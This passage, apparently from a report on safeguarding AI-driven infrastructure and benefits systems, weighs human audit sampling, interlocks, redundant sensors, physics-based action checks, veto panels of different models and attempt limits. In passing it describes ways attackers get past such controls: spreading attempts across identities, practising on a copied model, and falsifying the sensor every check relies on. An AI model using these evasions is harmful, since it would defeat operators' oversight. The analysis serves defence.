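| Different models with a veto | Differing from colleagues | Attacks on several language models |
| Limits on attempts | Becoming suspicious and escalating | Repeated attacks on language models |
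| Manual drills | Running things by hand | Recovery from real attacks |

### Approval and audit

A person who must approve each action can refuse it, but the radiologists' results suggest that many would approve a wrong action if the machine recommended it.

Organisations could measure how often staff catch a model's mistakes during normal work. Airport security already uses software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, so supervisors can count how many each screener catches. A benefits agency could similarly insert known forgeries among the claims its model has approved, which would also give caseworkers a reason to keep looking. The forgeries would have to resemble what a capable attacker would send, or caseworkers would only learn to spot the agency's own test items.

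Auditing a random sample takes less of the experts' time. If they review a share *r* of decisions and recognise a bad one with probability *d*, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* bad decisions is

1 − (1 − *rd*)ⁿ

If experts review a 1% sample of decisions and recognise every bad one they see, a fraud that needs 300 bad decisions has a 95% chance of being discovered. If they recognise only one bad decision in five, the chance falls to 45%. The chance of catching a single bad decision is 1% at best, and the review may come after the money has gone or the valve has opened. The experts should also decide before they see the model's answer, so that it can't sway them as colleagues' conclusions seem to have swayed the firearms examiners.

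American states already review random samples of food-assistance cases, and they could plant forgeries in those samples to find out what their reviewers miss.

### Fixed limits and second sensors

Engineers have long experience of testing interlocks, mostly against accidental faults. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, an interlock at the third of four levels may fail to act on at most one demand in 1,000. This rating doesn't measure resistance to an intruder who rewrites the interlock's program, and the attackers of 2026 disabled shutdown logic at some sites. Multiplying the permitted failure rate by a model's 2% error rate therefore doesn't show that only 0.002% of attacks could cause harm. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an international technical report from 2024 that covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Such a function can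 protect against attack only if somebody who takes over the AI can't alter the function by the same route.

An interlock also leaves an attacker free to do anything within its limit. A pressure limit would not have prevented the slow wear that the learning attacker in *Baiting AI* caused.

Independent sensors take the place of an operator checking a second gauge. A plant needs at least three sensors measuring the same quantity to outvote one false reading. An attacker then has to falsify two sensors consistently, which is harder only if the sensors are hard to reach. On the WADI water testbed, altering 4 of 82 readings was enough to hide most attacks. A plant with 80 sensors on one network may therefore be less secure than one with ten sensors and a mechanical gauge that somebody reads every hour.

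Other safeguards often depend on the same sensor, so one false reading can defeat them all. Suppose an attacker falsifies a reading so that a full tank appears half empty. The model calls for more water, and the operator, who sees the same reading, approves. A physics-based check predicts no overflow, and an interlock that uses the same sensor does not trip.

### Checking an action before it happens

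An experienced operator who hears a proposal to fill a nearly full tank would object. A physics-based check does this by calculating what an action would do before anyone carries it out. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, built one around a language model and tested it on data from the SWaT water-treatment plant. When a forecasting model expects the level in a tank to exceed 1,000 mm, the language model proposes three ways to drain it. The program rejects any proposal outside fixed bounds and estimates the effect of the others:

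new level = forecast level − drain rate × time the drain is open

It then picks the proposal with the lowest predicted peak. If every proposal would make things worse, it does nothing.

The researchers report that this prevented a breach of the limit in five of 15 trials, compared with four and two when they used other forecasting models. These counts are misleading, because the forecasting model predicted a breach in only eight of the trials, and the system prevented five of those. With the runner-up, which predicted only four breaches, the system prevented all four. A breach counted as prevented if the recalculated forecast stayed below 1,000 mm, and no water moved in any of the trials.

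The researchers describe two of their three attack types as false sensor readings. If the sensor was wrong, the tank wasn't filling, and draining it may be what an attacker wanted. The system drained the tank in three of these trials, two of which count among its five successes. The check can only detect an action that doesn't suit the reported level, so it can't detect when the report itself is false.

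The system carried out none of the proposals it classed as unsafe. That is encouraging, but some of the 16 rejected proposals were merely second best rather than unsafe, and Gopali and colleagues don't publish how many. A fixed rule already forbade adding water, so a simple limit might have stopped the worst mistakes without any forecast. Each decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, fast enough for a tank but not for a robotic arm. The researchers leave attacks on the forecasting model itself for later work.

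### Different models and fewer attempts

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions technical redundancy as a way to make AI robust. A second copy of the same model helps if a computer fails, but it will probably make the same mistake as the first on an adversarial input. A different model that can block the first one's decisions might replace the variety among human colleagues, who are less likely to all make the same mistake.

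A panel would have stopped every replayed attack in *NRT-Bench*, but Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacker beat all its targets on more than a quarter of tasks. Neither attacker was trying to get one text past a whole panel, so the attack success rate against a panel probably lies between these results. Measuring it would require an attacker that trains against the whole panel.

Every veto also blocks some legitimate actions. If each of four models wrongly refuses 3% of them, independently of the others, the panel refuses

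1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5%

This means extra work for caseworkers who handle benefit claims. In a plant, somebody would have to decide quickly whether to overrule the panel, and an attacker could try to influence that person instead.

A clerk would become suspicious of a claimant who returned for the tenth time, and limits on repeated attempts serve the same purpose in an AI system. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the most resistant model gave in to 0.5% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 39% chance in 100. A limit of ten would clearly help, although an attacker who learns from each failure would have better odds than these.

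*NRT-Bench* tested its message limit only in combination with other guardrails, so the limit's own effect is unknown. It may have been small, since almost all the successful attacks took no more than three turns. Attackers can get around such a limit by spreading their attempts over many identities, as Jaklitsch did, or by buying a copy of the model to practise on. Refused attempts are most useful to the defender when they also alert somebody, because an agency that rejects forgeries silently misses the warning that it is under attack.

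### Practising without the machine

Software cannot replace staff who drive to a pump and start it. Manual drills are meant to preserve that ability, and the joint guidance recommends that plants also write down how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. Recoveries from real attacks show that manual operation can work, but most were at organisations that still had enough staff and whose staff already knew the equipment.

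A useful drill would measure whether staff can restore service before stored water runs out or payments stop. Some drills should cover many sites at once, because an attack on a shared product would affect many sites. Drills should also include damaged safety equipment, since the attackers near Kyiv in 2016 apparently expected staff to restore power manually.

Practice costs money, which is probably why companies skimp on it. The Yokkaichi controller uses 40% less steam than manual operation, so manual operation uses about 67% more. If operators set the valves by hand for one shift in 20, the plant would use roughly 3% more steam and keep most of the saving. It is uncertain whether that would preserve their skill, because the results from the Polish and Norwegian doctors conflict. The plant would have to record how well each crew held the level, and schedule more manual shifts if the results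 declined.
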